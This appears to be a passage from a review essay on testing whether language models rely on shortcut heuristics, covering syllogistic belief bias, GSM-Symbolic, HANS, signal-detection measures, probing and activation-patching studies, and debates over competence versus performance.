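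In the first of these experiments, the tester gets the model's answer from the hypothesis alone, then checks whether the model gives the same answer when shown a premise that does not support that answer. This removes the need for the separate classifier used in the hypothesis-only baselines of 2018.

### Validity and plausibility in syllogisms

People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call belief bias. They tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is plausible and to reject a valid one if its conclusion is implausible. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models for this bias using syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. Each syllogism has one label for validity and another for believability.

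| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

For a model that judges arguments by their conclusions, the robins and the mice are supporting items, and the whales and the roses are conflicting items. The set has 40 basic syllogisms in four versions, which makes 160 items. Besides the original, one version swaps the premises, one replaces the nouns with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and one does both. The model's only task is to say whether the conclusion follows, by answering "correct" or "incorrect".

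Six models averaged above 95% on validity across four prompt types and three randomness settings: Gemini 2.5 Flash (99.6%), GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek V3.1. Scores this high leave little room for belief bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 100% of the supporting items and 99.2% of the conflicting ones right, and it gave the same answer to all four versions of a syllogism 99% of the time. On this fragment, it clearly distinguishes validity from plausibility. But the fragment is small, and logic textbooks have listed its valid forms for centuries, so the model could have learned the list.

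Poddar and colleagues also score the same answers against the believability labels and describe the top models, which get about 52%, as struggling with plausibility. But the models were not asked to judge plausibility, and they score low because they answer the question they were given well. The validity and believability labels match on 82 of the 160 items, so a perfect logician would score 51%.

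A model that scores low on validity can appear to have a belief bias because it favors one answer. Poddar and colleagues define belief bias as accuracy on supporting items, where believability matches validity, minus accuracy on conflicting items, where it doesn't. They find an average of 10.8 points, with 12 of the 14 models above zero. Their counts imply that the set has 18 valid believable items, 58 valid unbelievable ones, 20 invalid believable ones and 64 invalid unbelievable ones. A model that always answered "incorrect" would get 64 of the 82 supporting items right (78%) but only 20 of the 78 conflicting ones (26%), so it would show a belief bias of 52 points even though it ignored the conclusions.

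This effect can be calculated for each model. Let *r* be the share of valid arguments that it accepts and *f* the share of invalid ones. If believability made no difference to its answers, its bias would be

[18*r* + 64(1 − *f*)] / 82 − [58*r* + 20(1 − *f*)] / 78.

The table compares this with the published bias. The values of *f* come from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Validity accuracy (%) | Valid accepted, *r* (%) | Invalid accepted, *f* (%) | Published bias (points) | Bias expected from *r* and *f* alone (points) |
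|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 16 | 2 | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8 | 47 | 9 | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 72.7 | 43 | 0 | +28.0 | +30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.9 | 42 | 39 | +20.8 | +10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4 | 93 | 54 | −13.7 | −25 |

Nearly all of Llama 3.2 3B's published bias, the largest of the 14 models, comes from rejecting almost every conclusion. Gemma 3 27B leans towards believable conclusions by about 11 points compared with what its acceptance rates predict, as much as Llama 3.2 1B, although it appears to have the opposite of belief bias because it accepts too much. These corrected figures are rough because the test set labels every conclusion about made-up things such as blargs and zimons as unbelievable, although nobody has beliefs about them.

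Qwen3-Next Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, shows no sign of belief bias after the correction. It almost never accepted an invalid argument, but it rejected more than half of the valid ones. The scoring procedure may have caused some of these rejections. When it samples several answers to an item, it records "invalid" unless most of the readable ones say "correct", so long responses that never reach a one-word answer could count as rejections. Checking the raw responses, rather than the accuracy figure, would settle this.

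### School mathematics from templates

The same methods work outside NLI. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school-level word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and by 2024 models had nearly perfect scores on it. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. A model should do equally well on every version if it has learned the method, but best on the originals if it remembers the published problems.

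GSM-Symbolic tested models on math word problems from GSM8K with the names and numbers changed. Most of the models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from one version of the test to the next. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. A second test, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65 points. Adding solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, to the prompt helped little.

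Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models copy steps from their training data rather than reason. The first test supports this only weakly. Each version has only 100 problems. If a model had an independent 90% chance of solving each one, its scores would have a standard deviation of 3 points and could easily range from 84% to 96% over 50 versions by luck. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a drop in score may come from calculation errors rather than a failure to recognise the problem.

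The drops in accuracy on GSM-NoOp are far too large to be chance, but they have more than one possible cause. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model that subtracts the small kiwis may be following a habit learned from such problems, which would be a true shortcut, or making a reasonable guess that the writer mentioned them for a purpose. The study has no scores from people on the same items, so it doesn't show how often a careful pupil would make the same mistake.

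The models also differed widely. OpenAI's o1-preview, released only weeks before the study, was the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Its score fell 17.5 points on GSM-NoOp, about a quarter of the largest drop, and it did nearly as well on the new versions of the ordinary problems as on the originals. The results therefore don't support a conclusion about language models in general, even for the models of 2024.

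## What a pass or a failure can establish

### Sensitivity and bias

HANS has as many supporting items as conflicting ones, so three different models can all score 50% on it. A model that follows the overlap heuristic gets only the supporting items right. A model that guesses gets about half of each right. A model with the opposite rule, which answers "non-entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, gets only the conflicting items right.

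None of these models can tell a valid inference from an invalid one. They differ only in which answer they favour. Psychologists separate the two properties when they study, for example, whether a listener can hear a faint tone. They call the ability to distinguish sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), and calculate it as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

In an NLI test, the hit rate is the share of entailed items that the model labels "entailment", and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-entailed items that it gives that label. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.98) ≈ 2.05.

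The formula assumes that each item gives the model some amount of evidence for entailment, and that the model answers "entailment" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The evidence follows one bell curve for entailed items and another, equally wide, for non-entailed items. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′. The position of the cut-off determines the bias:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

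A negative c means that the model leans towards "entailment". For example, a model that gave this answer on 98% of entailed items and 96% of non-entailed ones would have a sensitivity of 2.05 − 1.75 = 0.30, so the two curves would overlap heavily. Its c would be −1.90, which is a strong lean. The table compares this model with the three models above and with the crowdworkers who judged HANS items.

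| Who answers | "Entailment" on entailed items (%) | "Entailment" on non-entailed items (%) | Average accuracy (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the overlap heuristic | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | −3.3 |
| Guessing model | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with the opposite rule | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | +3.3 |
| Model in the example | 98 | 96 | 51 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| HANS crowdworkers | 75 | 23 | 76 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

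(Since z is infinite at 0% and 100%, testers usually adjust the counts slightly. The values of 3.3 assume 1,000 items of each kind, with half an item added to each count of "entailment" answers and one to each total.)

The acceptance gap, which is the difference between the two rates, can move in the opposite direction from d′. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo accepted 67.5% of valid constituent inferences and 59.8% of invalid ones when given no examples. When given three MNLI examples, it accepted 96.7% and 90.7%. The examples narrowed the gap from 8 points to 6 but raised d′ from 0.21 to 0.52, because the same difference produces a larger d′ when both rates are near 0% or 100%.

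The gap is the better measure for a model that reliably answers a share *k* of the items correctly and answers the rest at random, choosing "entailment" with probability *g*. Its hit rate is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g* and its false-alarm rate is (1 − *k*)*g*, so the gap is exactly *k*. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can move the cut-off and check which measure stays constant. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the choice of measure affects whether the examples appear to have helped, but sensitivity was low by either measure.

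Averages over a whole diagnostic set can also mislead. BERT's 2019 answers on HANS give an overall sensitivity (d′) of 0.7, but the results differ greatly between constructions. Calculating d′ separately for each construction is more informative.

### What a failure leaves open

Guessing cannot explain a score near zero on a thousand two-choice items. Some regular habit must be producing the wrong answers, and the overlap heuristic is a good candidate because it predicts these errors. But *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that failure on a task implies a missing capacity only if no equally good explanation is compatible with having that capacity. The same caution applies to inferring a particular heuristic. HANS alone cannot exclude every rival explanation, but a tester could add items for which the explanations predict different answers.

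| Possible explanation | Items to add | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap heuristic | Invalid inferences with one new word in the hypothesis, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the banker" | The errors mostly disappear |
| A habit of answering "entailment" to short, plain sentences | The same items, in short and long versions | The errors remain in the short versions only |
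| An unfamiliar construction | The same inference in easier wording, such as "Before the actors presented, the doctors arrived", with the comma | The errors disappear although the overlap is still complete |
| A disputed label | Repeated human judgments of every item | The errors cluster on items that divide people |

Unfamiliar grammar is a poor explanation for BERT's failure on subject-object swaps, because they are the simplest sentences in HANS. McCoy and colleagues also cite Yoav Goldberg's finding that the same version of BERT did well at making verbs agree with their subjects, which at least sometimes requires distinguishing the subject from the object. This further supports the hypothesis that BERT had learned the relevant syntax but not how to use it for inference.

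Some other constructions are more likely to have disputed labels. The premise "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not strictly entail that they did, but someone who takes entailment to mean "very likely true" could accept the inference. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, notes that many disagreements between annotators reflect judgment rather than carelessness. Even a perfectly careful person will therefore disagree with the majority on some items, and would score zero on a test made up only of those items. Disputed labels cannot explain much of the failure on HANS, where three linguists agreed with the answer key 97% of the time.

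Supporting items, which the overlap heuristic answers correctly, can expose a wrong diagnosis. After one of the retraining experiments, BERT rejected every valid passive. The overlap heuristic would have accepted them, so the failure had to come from another rule.

### What a pass leaves open

Suppose a model makes no errors on 1,000 items. If its true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%. For *n* items,

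*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

which is 0.3% for 1,000 items. The bound applies to further items from the same generator, with the same templates and vocabulary. It says nothing about a construction that the generator cannot produce.

Even for the same generator, the bound is too optimistic if the items resemble one another. With *m* items per template and a correlation of ρ between the results on any two of them, *n* items carry roughly as much information as

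*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Let ρ be 0.5. A thousand items from ten templates are then worth about 20 independent items, and a perfect score bounds the error rate at only about 14%. A thousand items from 500 templates are worth about 667, which brings the bound below 0.5%. Writing more templates therefore helps far more than filling the old ones with new nouns.

HANS has only 15 subcases in which the shortcut heuristic gives the wrong label. If a model either masters a construction or fails it completely, a perfect score on all 15 is compatible with failure on up to 18% of such constructions. This figure also assumes that the 15 are a random sample, but McCoy and colleagues chose them by hand.

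A perfect score rules out consistent use of the overlap heuristic on the constructions tested, but it does not identify the rule the model uses instead. DA, for example, classified the conflicting constituent items correctly after retraining, although it ignores word order. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on forming questions, in which several network architectures all succeeded on the ordinary test but failed in different ways on sentences unlike their training data. The networks had learned different rules that the ordinary test could not distinguish.

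To claim that a model has learned the intended rule, a tester must first define what learning it would involve. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) offers a definition for linguistic tasks. If fluent speakers all rely on the same linguistic properties to do a task, those properties cause their answers, and other properties make no difference. A tester can check whether a model relies on the same properties by changing who visited whom, which should change its answer, and by changing the professions, which should not. Because there is no complete list of the properties that should be irrelevant, a finite test can support the claim but not prove it.

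A model can be competent without working the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare a table of memorised sums with a general algorithm for addition that differs from the human one. Only the algorithm amounts to competence, because it still works on sums that are not in the table. In a diagnostic set, the intended rule should therefore be defined by the answers it gives across new cases, not by the steps a linguist would take.

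How much a pass should raise a tester's confidence depends on how easily a model without the rule could have passed. In terms of odds,

odds after the pass = odds before × P(pass, given the rule) / P(pass, given a shortcut).

Suppose the odds that a model has the rule rather than a shortcut start at 1 to 1, and a model with the rule passes 95% of the time. If only 5% of models with a shortcut would pass, a pass raises the odds to 19 to 1. If the models have trained on the test's templates and 90% of those with a shortcut would pass, a pass raises the odds to only about 1.06 to 1. These figures are invented, but they show why a perfect score is much weaker evidence of the rule after training on HANS-like items.

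### What researchers find inside the model

Since several rules can produce the same answers, researchers have tried to identify the rule a model uses by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. One common tool is a probe, a small model trained to recover some property of the text from the activations. A syntax probe, for instance, is trained to reconstruct the tree of grammatical links between the words of a sentence.

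In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model judges grammar well if a probe recovers the tree accurately. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on the activations of each of 32 open models with up to eight billion weights, and compared the probes' accuracy with the model's score on BLiMP, a collection of 67 grammar tests. Each test has 1,000 minimal pairs, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

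Accuracy on the probes did not reliably predict accuracy on BLiMP. Differences between models in accuracy on the best-known kind of probe accounted for about 5% of the differences in their BLiMP scores, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The relationship was also not significant for subject-verb agreement, even though such agreement seems to depend directly on syntax. The exception was agreement between words such as "himself" and the nouns they refer to, where two of the three probes had some predictive value.

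Agarwal and colleagues doubt that even this exception is meaningful. As a control, they trained a fourth probe to recover similarities in word meaning, which should have little to do with grammar. Its accuracy still correlated strongly with scores on a BLiMP test of irregular word forms. They also checked whether the probe had found the most important link in individual sentences from four difficult tests, such as the link between subject and verb. The probe's success matched the model's on only 40% to 60% of pairs.

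The study does not rule out a modest relationship between probe and BLiMP scores. The estimated slope was 0.133, so a probe score ten points higher went with a BLiMP score 1.3 points higher. The *p*-value of 0.117 implies a 95% interval for the slope from about −0.04 to 0.30, so the true BLiMP difference could be as much as three points. Even a relationship of that size would be too weak for a researcher to replace a behavioural test with a probe.

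One likely reason is that a probe shows what information the activations contain, and the model may not use that information for its answer. This also makes it harder to interpret *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), which reports finding the most linguistic knowledge in activations, less in sentence probabilities, and the least in prompted answers. The model may have the extra knowledge but not use it, or the probe may have learned part of the task itself.

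Changing the activations gives better evidence of what a model uses. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) ran models on pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, copied the activation of a single component from one run into the other, and measured how the prediction changed. They mainly studied filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "who" appears far from its usual place, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of "liked".

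Attention heads are model components that carry information from one word to another. In Pythia 1B, a small open model, three of them accounted for much of the processing of all seven filler-gap constructions tested. Multiplying these heads' activations by up to 1.5 generally improved the model's BLiMP scores on these constructions. It also improved subject-verb agreement when a phrase or clause separated the two. A model needs much the same ability to recognize that "The managers near the scientist shouted" does not imply that the scientist shouted.

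They then tested whether amplifying such heads would help a model on HANS. They used Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model trained to follow instructions, and multiplied the activations of the heads involved in filler-gap dependencies by four factors.

| Factor | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51.6 |
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 52.3 |
| 1.2 | 53.5 |
| 1.5 | 54.9 |

Kumon and Yanaka read this as an improvement. The steady rise makes chance a less likely explanation, although they ran each experiment only once. But the gain is only 2.6 points, and the model still scores close to the 50% that guessing would give.

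The appendix with these results gives only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the model became more sensitive or merely less biased. Suppose the unchanged model answered "entailment" on 98% of entailed and 93.4% of non-entailed items, which would give the published accuracy of 52.3%. Its sensitivity, d′, would be 0.55. Moving its cut-off to the neutral position without changing its sensitivity would raise its accuracy to about 61%, so a small shift of the cut-off could produce the entire gain. Separate scores for the entailed and non-entailed items in HANS would show whether the gain came from such a shift.

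A model that passes on one construction may not pass on another. Words like "any" need a suitable context, such as a negation, a question or an "if" clause. Kumon and Yanaka found that the components that recognise these contexts differed from one construction to the next. A model that handles "any" correctly after "no" may process it differently after "if", so success on one construction is weak evidence about the other. The evidence is stronger for filler-gap dependencies, where the same heads serve all the constructions.

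They also found that a research tool can overfit its training data. Distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction in the activations affects the output, gave much weaker results when they changed the vocabulary and sentence templates. Copying activations, which involves no training, gave consistent results. Methods that learn from examples therefore need tests on new constructions for the same reason that language models do.

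### The dispute over competence and performance

Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence (what a speaker knows) from performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). For example, English speakers know the rules for building a sentence with several nested clauses but lose track of such a sentence because their memory is limited. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should allow for such limits in machines before concluding that a strange error reveals a deep difference from people.

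He takes his evidence mainly from image recognition. Many networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant", where people say "cat". When researchers trained networks on images whose texture gave no clue to the answer, the networks learned to rely on shape. They had made the earlier mistake because ordinary training had not required them to use shape, not because they were incapable of it. BERT improved rapidly after training on a few hundred subject-object swaps, which suggests the same about its use of word order.

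Firestone accepts that machines still fail some tasks when the comparison with people is fair. In one study, nine image networks learned to judge whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find this trivial, and neither eyesight nor the choice of answers could explain the difference. The researchers concluded that feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction only, have a fundamental weakness with visual relations. But even this kind of conclusion may be premature. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) examined visual reasoning tasks and report that feedback may not be necessary, contrary to earlier suggestions.

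Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on verb agreement in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen challenged this comparison. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt to make the conditions more equal, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

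His remedy is harder to apply to a test for shortcuts. People learn from practice items, so it is fair to give a model some too. But an example of the tested construction can teach the model the correct label for that construction, and the test then measures something else. A reasonable compromise is to give both people and models practice on the task and answer format, using constructions that do not appear in the test.

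Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three reasons why a competent language model might fail:

- **Demands unrelated to the ability.** A model may give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", yet do worse when a prompt asks which sentence is better English.
- **Too little computation.** A model that must answer at once may fail a problem that it solves when it can write out intermediate steps.
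- **Interference.** A network trained on a kind of arithmetic developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier continued to cause errors until further training removed them.

Researchers do not agree on how to measure competence in such cases. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that if the distinction between competence and performance applies to these models at all, the natural place to look for competence is in the probabilities they assign to sentences. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* looks for it in the activations instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when tested on whether it can track another person's false belief, a model without instruction training may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right continuation.

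The argument from interference is the most relevant to HANS but the least convincing there. BERT may well have had a mechanism that distinguished subjects from objects, which the overlap heuristic then overrode. But Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as separate from an ability only if the two are conceptually independent. Having to produce the letter "A" or "B" meets that condition, but having to resist the overlap heuristic does not, because much of the skill of judging entailment lies in recognising when the same words make a different claim. A model that always follows the heuristic may have the grammatical knowledge that inference requires, but it lacks the ability to make the inference.

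Critics can also hold models to a standard that people would not meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this bias "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. An example is demanding near-perfect scores from a model while excusing human mistakes as lapses of attention. The evidence from HANS does not depend on such a standard, because it rests on the imbalance in the models' errors, which the crowdworkers did not share.

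### Old failures and current models

Bowman, who earlier led the work on SNLI, accepts that HANS and similar sets exposed real weaknesses. He objects to later papers that present the failures of old models as facts about language models in general. His main example is Adversarial SQuAD, the reading comprehension test with misleading sentences. He collected these scores, which include partial credit, for the original questions and two adversarial versions.

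| Model | Year | Original | First adversarial version | Second adversarial version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In two years, models had closed about half the gap to a perfect score on both adversarial versions, but papers continued to cite the 2017 results as evidence about current systems. Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. A reader who surveys such work will compare new models' successes with older models' failures.

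Performance can differ greatly between generations of models. On a small set of commonsense questions about what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model with a similar design, reached 96%. Bowman therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The original HANS results came from BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, which is far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The test items target heuristics that HANS's designers expected such models to learn.

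He is especially critical of absolute scores on adversarially collected tests, for which people search for items that a particular model gets wrong. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a set of its own mistakes, so that score doesn't measure how often it errs. HANS is less open to this objection because its builders generated items from fixed templates rather than selecting them by BERT's answers, though its scores still depend on which constructions they chose.

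Bowman applies his rule to failures and not to successes because developers usually check that a new model can still do what the old one did, but have less reason to check whether it still fails where the old one failed. An old failure therefore goes out of date more easily than an old success. But only a new test, not a newer model's higher general scores, can show that the failure has gone.

### Why systematic errors matter

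Knowledge that a model has but does not apply does not help its users. If a model's answer to a lawyer is that a contract requires payment, when the contract requires it only under a condition, the error does the same damage whether the model misunderstood "if" or ignored it. For someone deciding whether to use the model, a consistent failure on valid, clearly worded test items is a defect even if further training would remove it.

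Systematic errors are also harder to correct than random ones. Suppose a model gets each item wrong 20% of the time, independently on each attempt. Taking the majority answer from five attempts reduces the error rate to about 6%. If the model instead applies a wrong rule to 20% of the items, it gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, so the error rate stays at 20%. The model's confidence may not reveal the error either. In the 2019 experiments on HANS, the models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability, even though they were wrong on most of the conflicting items.

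A shortcut can also cause harm because it works so well in testing. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that successfully identified malignant skin cancers in photographs, partly by relying on whether the picture contained a ruler, which was less common in photographs of harmless growths. That cue would be useless in a clinic that photographs every growth with a ruler, or none. Whether the network could have learned to examine the skin properly matters to its developers, but it does not help the patient.

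These points do not conflict with Firestone's. A failure can show that a model is unsafe for a particular purpose without showing that models of its kind are incapable of the task. To conclude that the model is unsafe, researchers need evidence that the failure occurs under the conditions of use. To conclude that such models are incapable, they need to rule out other explanations, including training data that the models could fit without learning the right rule.

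### Errors outside the fragment

The damage a shortcut does in ordinary use depends on how often the relevant constructions occur. If *w* is the share of inputs with a given construction and *e* is the model's error rate on them, then

overall error rate = Σ (over constructions) *w* × *e*.

Pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic are too rare in MNLI to affect the overall score noticeably, but they may be much more common in other uses. For example, 5% of the claims given to a program that checks summaries of news reports might turn "The minister said that the bridge is safe" into "The bridge is safe". If the program wrongly accepted 80% of these, they would add four percentage points to its overall error rate.

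Among models that differ only by chance in training, diagnostic scores seem to predict little about ordinary benchmark scores. For example, the 100 BERT models scored nearly the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS. Across generations of models, the two kinds of score can rise together, as they do for the three models in Bowman's table. But better models may make fewer errors of every kind, so this pattern cannot show that the adversarial score adds any information.

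Template sentences differ from most real text, but some evidence suggests that models process the two in similar ways. Kumon and Yanaka repeated their analysis on 20 naturally occurring sentences and found that the same three attention heads were involved. Agarwal and colleagues trained their syntax probes on text written by people, and the probes recovered grammatical links about as well in BLiMP's generated sentences. Both studies examined syntax and did not measure errors in practical tasks. Sentence length may also limit how far a fragment's results extend, since retraining on HANS-like items helped BERT much less with long comparatives than with short ones.

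A more direct test would use the 100 BERT models, because their overall ability is so similar. Researchers could collect inferences from real documents, label each by its grammatical construction, and check whether the models with the lowest HANS scores make the most errors on the constructions HANS covers. They would also need to compare errors on other constructions, to check that the low-scoring models were not simply worse overall.
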